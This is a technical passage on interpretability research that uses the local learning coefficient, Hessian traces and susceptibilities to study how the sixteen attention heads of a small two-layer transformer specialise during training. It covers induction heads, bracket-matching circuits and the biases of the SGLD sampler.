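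Identical settings therefore do not guarantee that two readings come out in the right order, and Wang and colleagues rely on that order. The same settings can rank two components wrongly if the loss rises quadratically for one and more slowly at first for the other. A researcher can test for this by repeating the measurement with a weaker pull towards the trained weights and checking whether the ranking changes.

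## Sixteen attention heads of a small language model during training

The settings nβ = 30 and γ = 200 in the last few examples come from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They measured all sixteen attention heads of a small language model at many points in its training to find out whether heads that end up with different jobs also have different readings, and when the readings separate.

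### The model and the sampler

The model has two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. Its residual stream is 256 numbers wide, its context holds up to 1,024 tokens, and its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens. Most of its roughly 3 million weights encode tokens and positions. If each head has the usual width of 256/8 = 32, its four matrices hold 4 × 256 × 32 = 32,768 weights, and the sixteen heads together hold about half a million. Each head's component LLC could then be at most 16,384, half its number of weights.

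Training took about 50,000 steps of 100 texts each, drawn from part of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes computer code. Hoogland and colleagues had already divided this run into five stages. The model first learns bigrams, which are common pairs of adjacent tokens. In the second stage it learns what Wang and colleagues call multigrams, which are longer sequences, some with gaps, such as "prevent … from". Heads that attend to the previous token form in the third stage, and heads that continue repeated sequences form in the fourth. In the fifth stage the model converges.

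For each head at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), they ran four SGLD chains with a step size of 0.001 and kept all 200 draws from each chain, with no burn-in. These chains are far shorter than the 50,000 steps that Lau and colleagues took, but strong localization quickly reduces the influence of the starting point. In a nearly flat direction, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − 0.001 × 200/2 = 0.9 before the noise is added, so the starting point has little effect after a few dozen steps. Keeping the early draws lowers such a direction's contribution by only about 2%, according to the quadratic formulas of the previous section. Timaeus, the research organisation where four of the five authors worked, reports that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often give consistent measurements even in large models. Consistent measurements can still share the same bias.

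The draws also fall further from the trained weights than the word "local" suggests. A weight that the loss does not constrain has a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. Matrices of this width commonly start training with entries of around 1/√256, or 0.06. If the trained weights are still about that size, a typical draw changes many of them by as much as their own value. The reading then describes a fairly wide neighbourhood of the trained head, the same concern Ji and colleagues raised about Pythia-1B.

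### Labels from ablation and attention

Wang and colleagues labeled the heads independently of the LLC to test whether its readings correspond to anything. For each head, they replaced its output with its average, found the 1,000 token positions in 100,000 training samples where the prediction worsened most, and looked at where the head had been attending. A program then checked each position for a known pattern, first a repeated sequence, then a closing bracket, then a sequence with gaps, and finally a sequence without gaps. They labeled the head with the pattern that explained the most positions, and also inspected the positions by hand.

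In the table, 1:6 means head 6 of layer 1. Numbering starts at zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

| Type | Heads | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attends to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to the current token; its purpose is partly unknown |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | If B followed A earlier in the text, predicts B when A appears again |
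| Bracket-matching | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Helps predict the second half of a pair, such as a closing bracket or the "nor" after "neither" |
| Other multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Helps predict memorised sequences, such as "Chamber of Commerce" |

Some of these labels are much better supported than others. Bracket patterns explain 98% of the positions for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7. "Multigram" is also partly a leftover category, since it covers every head that is not a previous-token, current-token or induction head. Bracket-matching heads are a special kind of multigram head.

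### Curves that start together and separate

The component LLC curves of the different heads are similar early in training and then diverge. Curves for heads of the same type tend to stay similar in height and to peak and turn at similar times.

The similar start probably reflects similar early jobs. After 8,500 steps, heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:7 were still helping to predict simple word sequences, although the first two later became previous-token heads and the third a bracket-matching head. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports the same order of events without using the LLC. All heads first focus on the positions that matter most statistically, and different heads take up different patterns later. This result held across different optimizers, dataset sizes and scales of the initial weights. In a simplified mathematical model, nearly identical heads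 converge on the dominant pattern together, until one starts to learn something new and the others compensate. These findings give good reason to think that heads start alike and then specialise, despite the sampler's faults.

To test whether the curves contain information about the types, Wang and colleagues grouped them with clustering algorithms, which find similar curves without using labels. One of these, k-means, places a chosen number of centres, assigns each curve to the nearest one, then moves the centres and repeats. They also tried a version of k-means that allows curves to be stretched in time, another that compares shapes and ignores heights, and a method that starts with each curve in its own group and merges groups step by step.

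All four algorithms grouped the second-layer heads in much the same way. With two clusters, the two induction heads formed one and the six multigram heads formed the other. With four clusters, the multigram heads split into three pairs, one of which contained the two bracket-matching heads, 1:3 and 1:5. The other two pairs, 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4, did not correspond to anything obvious in what the heads do. With still more clusters, the two induction heads separated.

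Clusters match head types less closely in the first layer, where the detailed results show some mixing despite the match described in the main text. With two clusters, the multigram head 0:0 joins the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, either 0:0 or the current-token head 0:5 splits off from that group, depending on the algorithm. Head 0:0 had an unusual history, spreading its attention over the spaces in the preceding text at 8,500 steps and becoming an ordinary multigram head only later. Its curve may therefore reflect a real difference in development that a label based on the finished model leaves out.

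Each layer has only eight curves, so the algorithm could have separated the two induction heads by chance. There are 28 ways to pick two heads out of eight, so an algorithm that separated a random pair would pick the induction heads one time in 28. The separation is therefore decent but not overwhelming evidence from a single layer. Wang and colleagues also chose the number of clusters by looking at the plots, because the standard scores for choosing it did not work well on so few curves. This matters less for the induction heads than for the finer pairs, because the induction heads separate at the first split.

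The algorithms also received more data than the ordinary component LLC. Each head's input was its curve on the Pile joined to its curve on computer code, which affects induction heads in a distinctive way. Part of the separation could therefore come from the code curves. However, they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the version that compares shapes performed best on the Pile curves alone.

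Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads confidently without the full curves, using only the readings from the end of training. The tool is therefore much weaker for someone who has only the finished model. Hoogland said in the interview with Filan that many techniques other than the LLC could probably group the heads too.

Most points on these curves come from the middle of training, when the weights are not at a minimum and the estimate is biased. The quadratic formulas make it possible to bound this bias. Suppose the loss still slopes with gradient g along some direction that is flat or curves upwards. The draws then settle slightly downhill, which lowers the estimate by at most

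(nβ)² g² / γ = 4.5 g²

The total reduction over all such directions is at most 4.5 times the squared length of the gradient with respect to the head's weights. A gradient of length 0.3 would give a reduction of at most about 0.4. The bound does not cover directions in which the loss curves downwards, where the error can be much larger. Computing the gradient at every checkpoint takes little time, so it would be easy to check whether a rise in a head's curve reflects growing complexity or only a shrinking gradient.

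The readings of the multigram heads begin to fall after the second stage, while the model as a whole is still improving. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports a similar decrease in transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, where the LLC falls as the model learns more structured solutions, such as a division of labour between heads. That LLC describes the whole network, so it is not directly comparable to the readings for single heads, but both results are evidence that learning does not always add complexity. Wang and colleagues compare the decreases to the pruning of connections in a developing brain, but avoid the word "forgetting" because its meaning here is unclear.

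### Memorised sequences and higher readings

The second-layer heads also differ in their component LLCs at the end of training. To measure how much each head had memorised, Wang and colleagues counted the distinct bracket patterns and word sequences among its 1,000 most affected positions. Heads with more distinct sequences tend to have higher component LLCs. The induction heads and the bracket-matching heads, whose behaviour a short rule can describe, have lower ones.

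This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a measure of information. An induction head can apply one rule to any pair of tokens, whereas a head that completes hundreds of set phrases must store something about each of them, and every stored detail requires some precision in the weights. The heads that had to store more did have higher LLCs, though the mathematics does not guarantee this, as the lookup-table example from Lau and colleagues showed. Hoogland told Filan about similar correlations in other small networks, in which the learning coefficient rises with the size or number of tasks to be memorised.

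The evidence for this link is still limited. The second layer has only six multigram heads, and a count based on 1,000 positions covers only part of what a head has stored. The count also favours sequences for which removing the head does the most damage. A head's overall importance could also produce the same correlation. If the model depends heavily on a head for many kinds of prediction, the loss may rise steeply when the head's weights change, and the count of distinct sequences will also be high. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train models on texts with different numbers of set phrases and check whether the readings change with that number.

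Wang and colleagues trust the order of these readings, but their experiment used the same settings that put the two components of (|v|² − u)² in the wrong order. If the loss rises slowly at first in many directions of the induction heads' weights, the heads' low readings could partly come from the choice of γ = 200, the only value the experiment used.

### Two induction heads on code

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, have almost the same component LLC at the end of training, so they look like duplicates by that measure.

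Wang and colleagues then measured every head again with the loss on computer code from GitHub. As they expected, induction heads had higher readings on code than on the Pile, and the heads that store memorised English phrases had lower readings. They had reasoned that code constantly repeats variable names and bits of syntax, and that many of the memorised phrases hardly ever occur in it.

The measurement was also well above that of induction head 1:7 for the other induction head, 1:6. This suggested that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition that are common in code. To test this, the researchers ablated each head in turn and collected the predictions that worsened most. The examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation, special characters and other structural text than those for 1:7. This strengthens the finding considerably, because the test uses a different method and is based on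 individual predictions.

The code curves also suggested that the heads formed at different times, since the curve of 1:7 rises and peaks several thousand steps before that of 1:6. The researchers checked this with a standard score for in-context learning, which is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th. The score falls as a model gets better at using what it has already read. With 1:7 ablated, most of the remaining induction should come from 1:6, and the score did drop when the code curve of 1:6 peaked. With 1:6 ablated, the score dropped when the curve of 1:7 peaked. The researchers also took readings with both heads' weights free at once, and used related readings to trace a circuit for nested brackets.

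The trained weights may not be at a minimum of the loss on code, so each head's reading may be too low by a different amount, and part of the gap between 1:6 and 1:7 could come from this error. The ablated examples and the in-context learning score make it unlikely that error accounts for the whole gap, but neither can confirm the gap's size.

Code also seems to be an unusually informative dataset. Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement for the whole model on other text, including children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and several human languages. Most of the curves looked like the ordinary LLC curve shifted up or down, and only programming languages changed the shape much. Among the four scientific fields, mathematics abstracts gave the highest readings, followed by computer science, physics and economics. On some datasets the fall in the third stage began up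 to a thousand steps earlier than in the original measurement. Wang and colleagues attribute such shifts mainly to a small change in the sampler setting nβ, from 23 to 30. Differences of a few hundred steps between curves with different settings are therefore hard to interpret. This doesn't affect the gap of several thousand steps between the two induction heads, because both curves used the same settings.

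### Simpler measures of curvature

SGLD takes careful tuning, so an easier measurement would be useful if it gave the same curves. Wang and colleagues tried three measurements that use the Hessian.

The trace of the Hessian H is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It can be estimated without writing down the full matrix. If v is a vector whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, the average of vᵀHv over many such vectors approximates the trace. Each estimate used 50 random vectors and 100 data samples, and changing these numbers had little effect on the results apart from noise.

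For the whole model, the trace shows the boundaries between the first and second stages and between the third and fourth, but not the one between the second and third. After the fourth stage, the LLC mostly levels off while the trace continues to rise.

The trace of a single head's part of the Hessian also separates some types of head. In the first layer, the current-token head's curve stands out by its height, and the previous-token heads share a long plateau. The types are harder to tell apart in the second layer, where induction head 1:7 peaks later than the other heads but 1:6 could be mistaken for a multigram head. Many of the curves are so jagged that a reader can't tell a real peak from noise, whereas the component LLC has clear turning points. The head traces were even noisier on code. Some earlier runs with less computation had given cleaner traces, so Wang and colleagues suspected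 a problem with their method and called the comparison on code inconclusive.

At the end of training, though, the trace ranks the heads in a similar order to the component LLC. If only the order of the LLC readings can be trusted, the final ranking gives little reason to prefer them to the trace. The reason to prefer the LLC has to come from the training curves, where it separates the induction heads better.

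Wang and colleagues argue that agreement between the two measures is meaningful because the calculations are so different. One uses second derivatives at a single point, and the other uses losses and gradients at many nearby points, so they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. This is a fair argument about errors in the code or in the sampling. But the quadratic formula predicts that the two should partly agree. When every curvature is small compared with γ/(nβ), which is 6.7 here, the component LLC estimate is approximately

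½ · (nβ/γ) · trace = 0.075 × trace

The trace and the LLC estimate diverge when some curvatures are large. The largest curvature in the whole model at any point in training was about 5,000. A direction with that curvature adds 5,000 to the trace but at most 0.5 to the LLC estimate. A thousand directions with a curvature of 1 would add only 1,000 to the trace but about 65 to the LLC estimate. A few directions with very large curvature can therefore dominate the trace, which might explain why it is so jagged and why it keeps rising after the LLC has levelled off.

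Whether or not the curves agree, comparing them does not show how much the LLC adds beyond curvature, because a different summary of the same Hessian could also have produced the smoother curves. Ji and colleagues make the general point that, near a trained network, the LLC estimate is a function of the curvature plus corrections, so a researcher has to compute both to find out what the corrections contribute.

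The step size may also have been too large for the sampler. With a step size h, plain SGLD is stable along a direction of curvature μ only if h(nβμ + γ) is below 4, which at the settings used here requires μ to be below about 127. Even well below that limit, the finite step inflates the estimate, so a direction with a curvature of 60 would contribute twice as much as it should. The largest curvature of 5,000 is for the whole model, and the curvatures within a single head may be far smaller. Measuring the largest curvature within each head would show whether the step size affected the results.

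The Fisher trace is the trace that the Hessian would have if the text came from the model's own predictions. The loss then cannot curve downwards in any direction, which makes the Fisher trace easier to interpret in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues computed it only for the whole model, using 30 generated texts and 5 random vectors. Each checkpoint needed new texts because the model's predictions change during training, and these texts added noise. The curve otherwise looked much like that of the Hessian trace, so they did not pursue it.

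The rank of the Hessian is closer to the LLC in theory, since half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. Estimating the rank in practice requires choosing how small a curvature counts as zero. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 500 and a moving threshold at 7% of the largest current curvature, again for the whole model only. The estimated rank barely changed early in training with the fixed threshold, and showed no pattern that they could interpret with the moving one. They regard both results as inconclusive.

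A threshold of 500 is too high for a fair test of the rank. By the quadratic formula, a direction with a curvature of 20 contributes 0.375 to the LLC estimate, three quarters of the maximum, but adds nothing to the rank. The two measurements therefore counted largely different directions. A lower threshold might have produced a rank curve much closer to the LLC curve.

### Three more training runs

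The results so far come from a single training run. Wang and colleagues repeated the training three times with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

The same types of head appeared in every run, but in different places and numbers. Every run produced exactly one current-token head. Two of the four runs had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two had one of each. The induction heads were 1:6 and 1:7 in the original run, and 1:1 and 1:3 in another. Some runs had no third stage, meaning that the LLC of the whole model never went through a period of decline. But the readings of the multigram heads began to fall after the second stage in every run.

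To test whether the curves generalise, they assigned each head in the new runs to the cluster from the original run that its curve matched best. They used the clustering method that compares the curves' shapes because it transferred better than the others. Most heads joined a cluster of their own type. The exceptions included two heads in the first layer. In the second run, with three clusters, a previous-token head joined the cluster of current-token heads. In the third run, the clusters did not separate the current-token head from the others.

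Of the 48 new heads, 37 are multigram heads, so a procedure that called every head a multigram head would be right 77% of the time. The two errors are therefore better judged against the other eleven heads: three current-token heads, four previous-token heads and four induction heads. The errors affect one of the current-token heads and one of the previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues mention no misassigned induction heads. The induction result is the most convincing, particularly because the induction heads sit at different positions in the layer in different runs, so the cluster must reflect something about their job.

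The new runs still share one architecture and one training set. They also lack a useful control, a network whose heads never specialise. Component LLCs might diverge during training for reasons unrelated to function, such as growing weights. If the control's curves diverged just as much, the divergence in the original model would be weaker evidence of specialisation, although the match between particular curves and particular head types would still need explaining.

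Later studies of the same model measured susceptibilities instead. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used them to separate its induction heads from its multigram heads, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) extended the measurements to three further seeds. Both support the division into types, but they cannot show whether component LLC curves would recover head types in a model with MLP blocks or more layers. Testing this in larger models would also require knowing what their components do. Ji and colleagues note that earlier measurements in large pretrained models covered either the whole model or components whose roles nobody had established independently, so there was nothing to check the results against.

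## Heads that work together: an induction pair and a bracket-matching circuit

When one head is measured, the other fifteen are held at their trained weights, but some predictions depend on several heads at once. Wang and colleagues studied two such groups in their two-layer model. One is a pair of induction heads that work side by side, and the other is a set of first-layer heads that feed into a bracket-matching head in the second layer.

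### How induction spans two layers

Suppose a text contains the name "Marta Kowal" and later "Marta" again, with each name a single token. Predicting "Kowal" the second time takes two heads. At the first "Kowal", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "Marta" and adds information about it to the vector at "Kowal", which then encodes both tokens. At the second "Marta", an induction head in the second layer attends to the first "Kowal", because that position's vector encodes "Marta" as the previous token, and raises the probability that "Kowal" comes next.

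The component LLC of induction head 1:6 therefore measures how precisely that head's weights must be set when the first-layer heads already provide the inputs it uses and the other induction head, 1:7, already performs part of the induction.

### Both induction heads free at once

The separate code curves of heads 1:7 and 1:6 peak several thousand steps apart. Wang and colleagues also measured a joint curve, with the weights of both heads free at once, which peaks when the model's overall in-context learning score finishes dropping.

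Two heads that affect the loss independently could also produce a joint peak at a similar time, so the timing alone is not evidence that these heads interact. If they were independent, the pair's LLC curve would be the sum of their separate curves. Both curves rise before the earlier peak and fall after the later one, so the sum would peak somewhere between the two.

The height of the joint curve is more informative. For a quadratic loss, the gap between the joint estimate and the sum of the separate ones comes from the cross entries of the Hessian, which are the second derivatives of the loss with respect to one weight in each head. If all curvatures are small compared with γ/(nβ), expanding the quadratic formula gives

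sum of separate estimates − joint estimate ≈ (nβ/γ)² × (sum of the squared cross entries)

At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the factor in front is 0.0225. For the earlier two-weight example with a cross entry of 0.99, the approximate gap is 0.022 and the exact gap is 0.015. The joint reading can also exceed the sum if each head can stand in for the other, as with the loss (uv)². Freeing both heads together therefore adds one number that the separate readings can't provide. Wang and colleagues discuss only the timing of the joint curve, not this gap.

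There is some reason to expect a gap. The earlier ablations suggest that each induction head can do part of the task without the other. Both heads also add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a stronger output from one could make up for a weaker output from the other.

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) contains an exactly solvable case of this. Three attention heads each contribute a coefficient for each of three input features, and the loss constrains only the three totals. Suppose small weight changes in any head can raise or lower each of its coefficients. Each head alone is then subject to three constraints and has an LLC of 3/2. The three heads together are subject to the same three constraints, so their joint LLC is also 3/2, although the separate values sum to 9/2. These LLCs don't depend on how the totals are divided among the heads, so even knowing every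 separate and joint LLC exactly would not show which head contributes most.

Heads can also behave alike on average without being interchangeable. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examined a small transformer in which all eight second-layer heads had the same attention pattern on average but often differed on individual sequences. Their effects did not simply add up, which the paper takes as a preliminary sign that the heads are tightly coupled.

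### The cost of checking every pair

A network with m components has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which gives 120 for the sixteen heads here and 10,296 for the 144 components of Pythia-1B. Sixteen heads also form 560 groups of three. With four chains of 200 draws per reading, measuring all 120 pairs at a single checkpoint would take 96,000 sampling steps, nearly twice the number of steps in the whole training run. Wang and colleagues report a joint curve for one pair, which they already had reasons to investigate.

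Multiplying the Hessian by a random vector screens for coupling with less computation. The vector has random entries of +1 or −1 for one head's weights and zero for all others. The product has a part for every other head, and the average squared length of each part equals the sum of the squared Hessian entries between the two heads. Each multiplication therefore covers fifteen pairs, and the computation grows with m instead of m². The method detects only quadratic coupling, so it would miss the coupling in a loss like (uv)².

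There is no theoretical reason to expect the cross entries to be zero. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) notes that heads that compute independently can still be coupled through their shared inputs, output projection or loss. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives the Hessian of a complete transformer layer in 25 blocks, including explicit terms for interactions between attention and MLP weights.

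In practice, individual cross entries may be small. *CommuteProp* (2026) split Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, into parts for distributed fine-tuning and measured the cross entries between them. The median cross entry was 7% of the median entry within a part, and the 99th-percentile cross entry was 5% of the 99th-percentile entry within a part. But small entries can add up to a strong coupling if they form a consistent pattern. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 block whose entries all equal 0.001 couples one direction in each part with strength 1.

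Heads may also be the wrong units to pair. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits query and key matrices into smaller pieces and measures how strongly the pieces interact. One query piece and one key piece together produced previous-token attention in several heads. Removing their interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them substantially. A search over pairs of heads would find only separate parts of this mechanism.

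### Eight heads sampled together in a larger model

Ji and colleagues jointly sampled a larger group, the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B, while the model predicted closing brackets in artificial strings. They also removed the heads one at a time and all together. The ablation columns below show how much each removal lowered the correct closing bracket's logit relative to a wrong one's. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

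| Training step | LLC estimate, heads sampled jointly | Sum of eight separate estimates | Effect of ablating all eight | Sum of eight separate ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 143,000 | 3.90 | 4.14 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing any one head has little effect, but removing all eight does a lot of damage. The sampled estimates barely reflect this. Their gap is 2%, which is within the sampling error. It becomes clear only at the end of training, when the ablation effects are almost additive. On brackets in natural text, the gap stays below 1% at all three steps, again within the error.

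Part of the explanation is the tight localization, which can keep the gap small even for strongly coupled heads, as in the two-weight example. Another part is that ablation removes a head completely, while the draws stay near the trained weights.

Even exact LLCs can miss an interaction. Ji and colleagues construct a model with two adjustable output strengths, a and b, and loss

log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab)

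Here cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, and log cosh x is close to x²/2 for small x. Near a = b = 0 the third term is far smaller than the other two, so each strength has LLC 1/2 and the pair has LLC 1 for every value of κ. But changing both strengths by one unit raises the loss by log cosh κ more than the two separate changes combined, and this excess grows without bound as κ increases. The LLCs of two components can therefore add exactly even when the components do not work independently.

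*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) derives an exact formula for such an extra effect of ablating weights in two layers at once, and concludes that this effect is generally not zero.

To look for such interactions, Ji and colleagues scaled the outputs of two components slightly up and down. They measured the part of the joint response that neither component could produce alone, and compared it over training with the non-additive part of the effect of ablating both. They did this for 43 pairs that a circuit analysis had already linked and for 43 control pairs. After they adjusted for curvature, overall loss and training time, the median rank correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for the circuit pairs on three fresh sets of strings, and about 0.05 for the controls. The difference is repeatable but small. The method varies two numbers per pair instead of sampling millions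 of weights, so it could help shortlist pairs for joint sampling.

### First-layer heads and nested brackets

The second group in the small model involves head 1:5, which helps close brackets and usually attends to the matching opening bracket. Nesting makes this harder because the model has to distinguish brackets that are still open from those already closed. In "(a (b) c", for example, the inner pair is complete but the outer bracket is still open. A second-layer head may depend on the first layer to make this distinction.

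Wang and colleagues looked for such help in the third stage of training because they expected the layers to start cooperating then. A single head can predict simple multigrams, and until about that stage the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model. They also expected the cooperation to displace some of the simple sequences that heads had stored earlier.

To test this with weight sampling, they first trained a one-layer transformer on the same kind of text. They then measured each head's LLC, replacing the usual loss with the divergence between the one-layer and two-layer models' predictions. They interpret the result as how much information the head has about patterns simple enough for one layer.

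These readings resemble the ordinary ones early in training and diverge from them around the third stage, when they begin to fall in the first-layer multigram heads and rise in the second-layer heads. The second-layer readings decline only in the fifth stage, and by much less. Some other heads also show a large relative fall, but those heads had visibly changed function. The fall in the first-layer multigram heads was more surprising because ablation showed that they still mainly helped predict multigrams.

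The bias from measuring away from a minimum could contribute to this fall, since the two-layer model's predictions move further and further from the one-layer model's. This bias does not obviously explain why second-layer readings rise in the third stage.

The remaining evidence comes from other methods. Wang and colleagues ablated heads at two points in training and found that some jobs had moved between heads. At 8,500 steps, head 0:0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, and 0:0 helped with "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago". Head 0:7 also started with simple word sequences but came to affect many of the same bracket patterns as 1:5.

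The researchers then used path patching to test the link to 1:5 directly, on artificial sentences with parentheses. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages and saved the output that 1:5 then produced. They inserted this output into an otherwise normal run, so any change in the loss had to come through 1:5.

The procedure began to increase the loss on nested brackets at about the time the researchers had predicted. It also hurt performance on unnested brackets for a while during the fourth stage, but that effect was small by the end of training. This difference is the best evidence for the circuit, since a general disruption of 1:5 should have hurt both kinds of sentence. The procedure changed all the first-layer multigram heads together, so it does not show how much 0:7 contributes by itself.

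The last piece of evidence is the K-composition score, a measure from earlier work on transformer circuits of how strongly a later head's keys depend on what an earlier head writes to the residual stream. For an earlier head h₁ and a later head h₂ it is

‖ W_QK W_OV ‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖ )

W_OV, the product of h₁'s value and output matrices, maps what that head reads to what it writes. W_QK is the product of h₂'s query and key matrices, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is zero if nothing h₁ can write affects h₂'s keys, and it never exceeds 1. Two unrelated matrices in a residual stream 256 numbers wide would score about 1/√256, or 0.06. In the induction circuit, K-composition lets an induction head use the output of a previous-token head.

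The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fall in the second stage and begin to rise again in the fourth. Each first-layer head's scores with the different second-layer multigram heads rise and fall nearly in step. Meanwhile, the scores between multigram heads and induction heads begin to fall. Wang and colleagues call this pattern of cooperation the multigram circuit.

The composition scores would be weak evidence alone because they depend only on the weights. They show that a later head could use an earlier head's output, but not that any prediction relies on it. Here they agree with the path patching, which does show that predictions rely on the connection. The scores between the current-token head, 0:5, and the second-layer multigram heads rise sharply towards the end of the fourth stage, then drop just as sharply.

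The single-head curves suggested where and when to look for an interaction, and the interventions and composition scores provided evidence for it. Wang and colleagues do not report a joint reading for head 1:5 and the first-layer heads, so it remains unknown whether these heads' weights can compensate for one another, or whether a search based on weight sampling alone would have found the circuit.

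## Which text each head responds to

Wang and colleagues found a difference between the two induction heads by sampling each head's weights a second time, using the loss on code. Comparing every head on a dozen kinds of text would take a dozen sampling runs per head, and comparing individual tokens would be impractical. Baker and colleagues avoided the extra runs in the same two-layer model. They used draws taken on the ordinary data to work out how a head's expected excess loss would change if the training data contained slightly more of a given kind of text. They call the result a susceptibility, after the quantity in physics that describes how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field.

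### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Let q be the training distribution and q′ some other distribution, such as computer code. If a fraction h of the training data comes from q′ instead of q, the loss becomes

L_h(w) = (1 − h) L(w) + h L′(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w)

where L′ is the loss on q′ and ΔL = L′ − L. The local posterior changes to

p_h(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L(w) − nβ h ΔL(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|² )

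Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights. Its average under p_h is a ratio N(h)/Z(h), where Z is the integral of the exponential above and N is the integral of φ times that exponential. Differentiating the exponential with respect to h multiplies it by −nβ ΔL. At h = 0 this gives N′/Z = −nβ E[φ ΔL] and Z′/Z = −nβ E[ΔL], so by the quotient rule

d/dh E_h[φ] = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = −nβ ( E[φ ΔL] − E[φ] E[ΔL] )

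The bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility as this derivative divided by nβ:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The right-hand side involves only the original posterior, so a researcher can test any number of datasets with one set of draws. Each further dataset requires only computing its loss at those draws.

The derivative describes how a probability distribution around fixed trained weights would shift. It does not predict what the network would do if training continued on the new mixture. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) stresses this difference. The size of χ also depends on how far q′ is from q, so Baker and colleagues warn against comparing sizes across datasets. Comparing different heads on the same dataset avoids that problem.

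### One token at a time

The loss on a dataset is an average over its tokens, so the covariance splits into one piece per token. Write ℓ_xy(w) for the loss on token y after context x. The per-token susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov( φ, ℓ_xy − L )

and the susceptibility to a dataset is the average of χ_xy over the tokens in it. Baker and colleagues checked this numerically. They had estimated the dataset values with mixtures containing 10% of the new text, so the per-token averages should be ten times as large. The fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

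For a head, φ is the excess loss when only that head's weights change. Suppose there are two equally likely draws, and the second worsens the network's predictions more overall.

| | First draw | Second draw | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss φ | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Loss on token A | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.02 |
| Loss on token B | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.01 |
| Loss on token C | 1.5 | 1.3 | +0.02 |

Weight changes that hurt the network overall also hurt the prediction of token A, so the head's trained weights seem to support A. Baker and colleagues say that the head "expresses" A. The same weight changes make token C more probable, so the trained weights were holding C back, and the head "suppresses" it. A negative susceptibility indicates that the head supports a token, and a positive one indicates that the head suppresses it.

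A positive susceptibility can mean that a head works against a continuation, or only that it helps that continuation less than average. For example, the head has no effect on token B, but the token's susceptibility is positive because the formula compares each token with the average token, whose loss rose by 0.2. Before their main analysis, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's mean over all sampled tokens. This sets zero at the average token, so the ambiguity remains.

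They also tested a more literal idea of suppression, that heads with positive values write something into the residual stream that directly lowers the token's logit. For each head, they compared a token's average susceptibility with the average direct effect of the head's output matrix on that token. The relation was negligible in every head, and its sign varied from head to head.

### One average from each distribution

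To tie φ to a component, Baker and colleagues define it as

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [ L(w) − L(w*) ]

The factor δ(u − u*) is a delta function, which makes an integral count only the weights with u = u*. The covariance contains three averages. Two of them, E[φ ΔL] and E[φ], include the delta function, so the sampler must hold the other weights fixed. The third, E[ΔL], does not include it, so all weights vary. Write E_C for an average over the component-restricted posterior and E_full for one over the full posterior, and from here on let φ stand for the excess loss alone. The estimate is

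estimate = −E_C[φ ΔL] + E_C[φ] E_full[ΔL]

An ordinary covariance would have E_C[ΔL] at the end. Adding and subtracting E_C[φ] E_C[ΔL] separates the two effects:

estimate = −Cov_C(φ, ΔL) + E_C[φ] ( E_full[ΔL] − E_C[ΔL] )

The covariance term is the rate at which the component's expected excess loss changes when the data shifts and the rest of the network stays frozen, which is what a head's susceptibility naturally means.

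The mismatch term is not a coding mistake, because it follows from the definition. The delta function picks out a slice of weight space, and the average of φ_C depends on how much probability density lies on that slice as well as on the excess loss there. When the data shift, the density p_h(u*) changes too:

(1/nβ) · d/dh log p_h(u*) = E_full[ΔL] − E_C[ΔL]

So the mismatch term records whether the new data make the trained values of all the other weights more or less probable, multiplied by the head's expected excess loss. This is mostly a fact about the rest of the network. (The exact derivative also has an overall factor p(u*), one positive number per head, which the estimator leaves out.)

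A model with identical weights shows how large the mismatch term can be. Suppose that the network has M independent weights, m of them in the component, and that each has curvature μ and variance s². Let ΔL have curvature α in every weight, so that a positive α means that disturbing any weight hurts this token more than the average token. The square of a Gaussian weight has mean s² and variance 2s⁴, which gives

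−Cov_C(φ, ΔL) = −½ m μα s⁴

E_C[φ] ( E_full[ΔL] − E_C[ΔL] ) = +¼ m (M − m) μα s⁴

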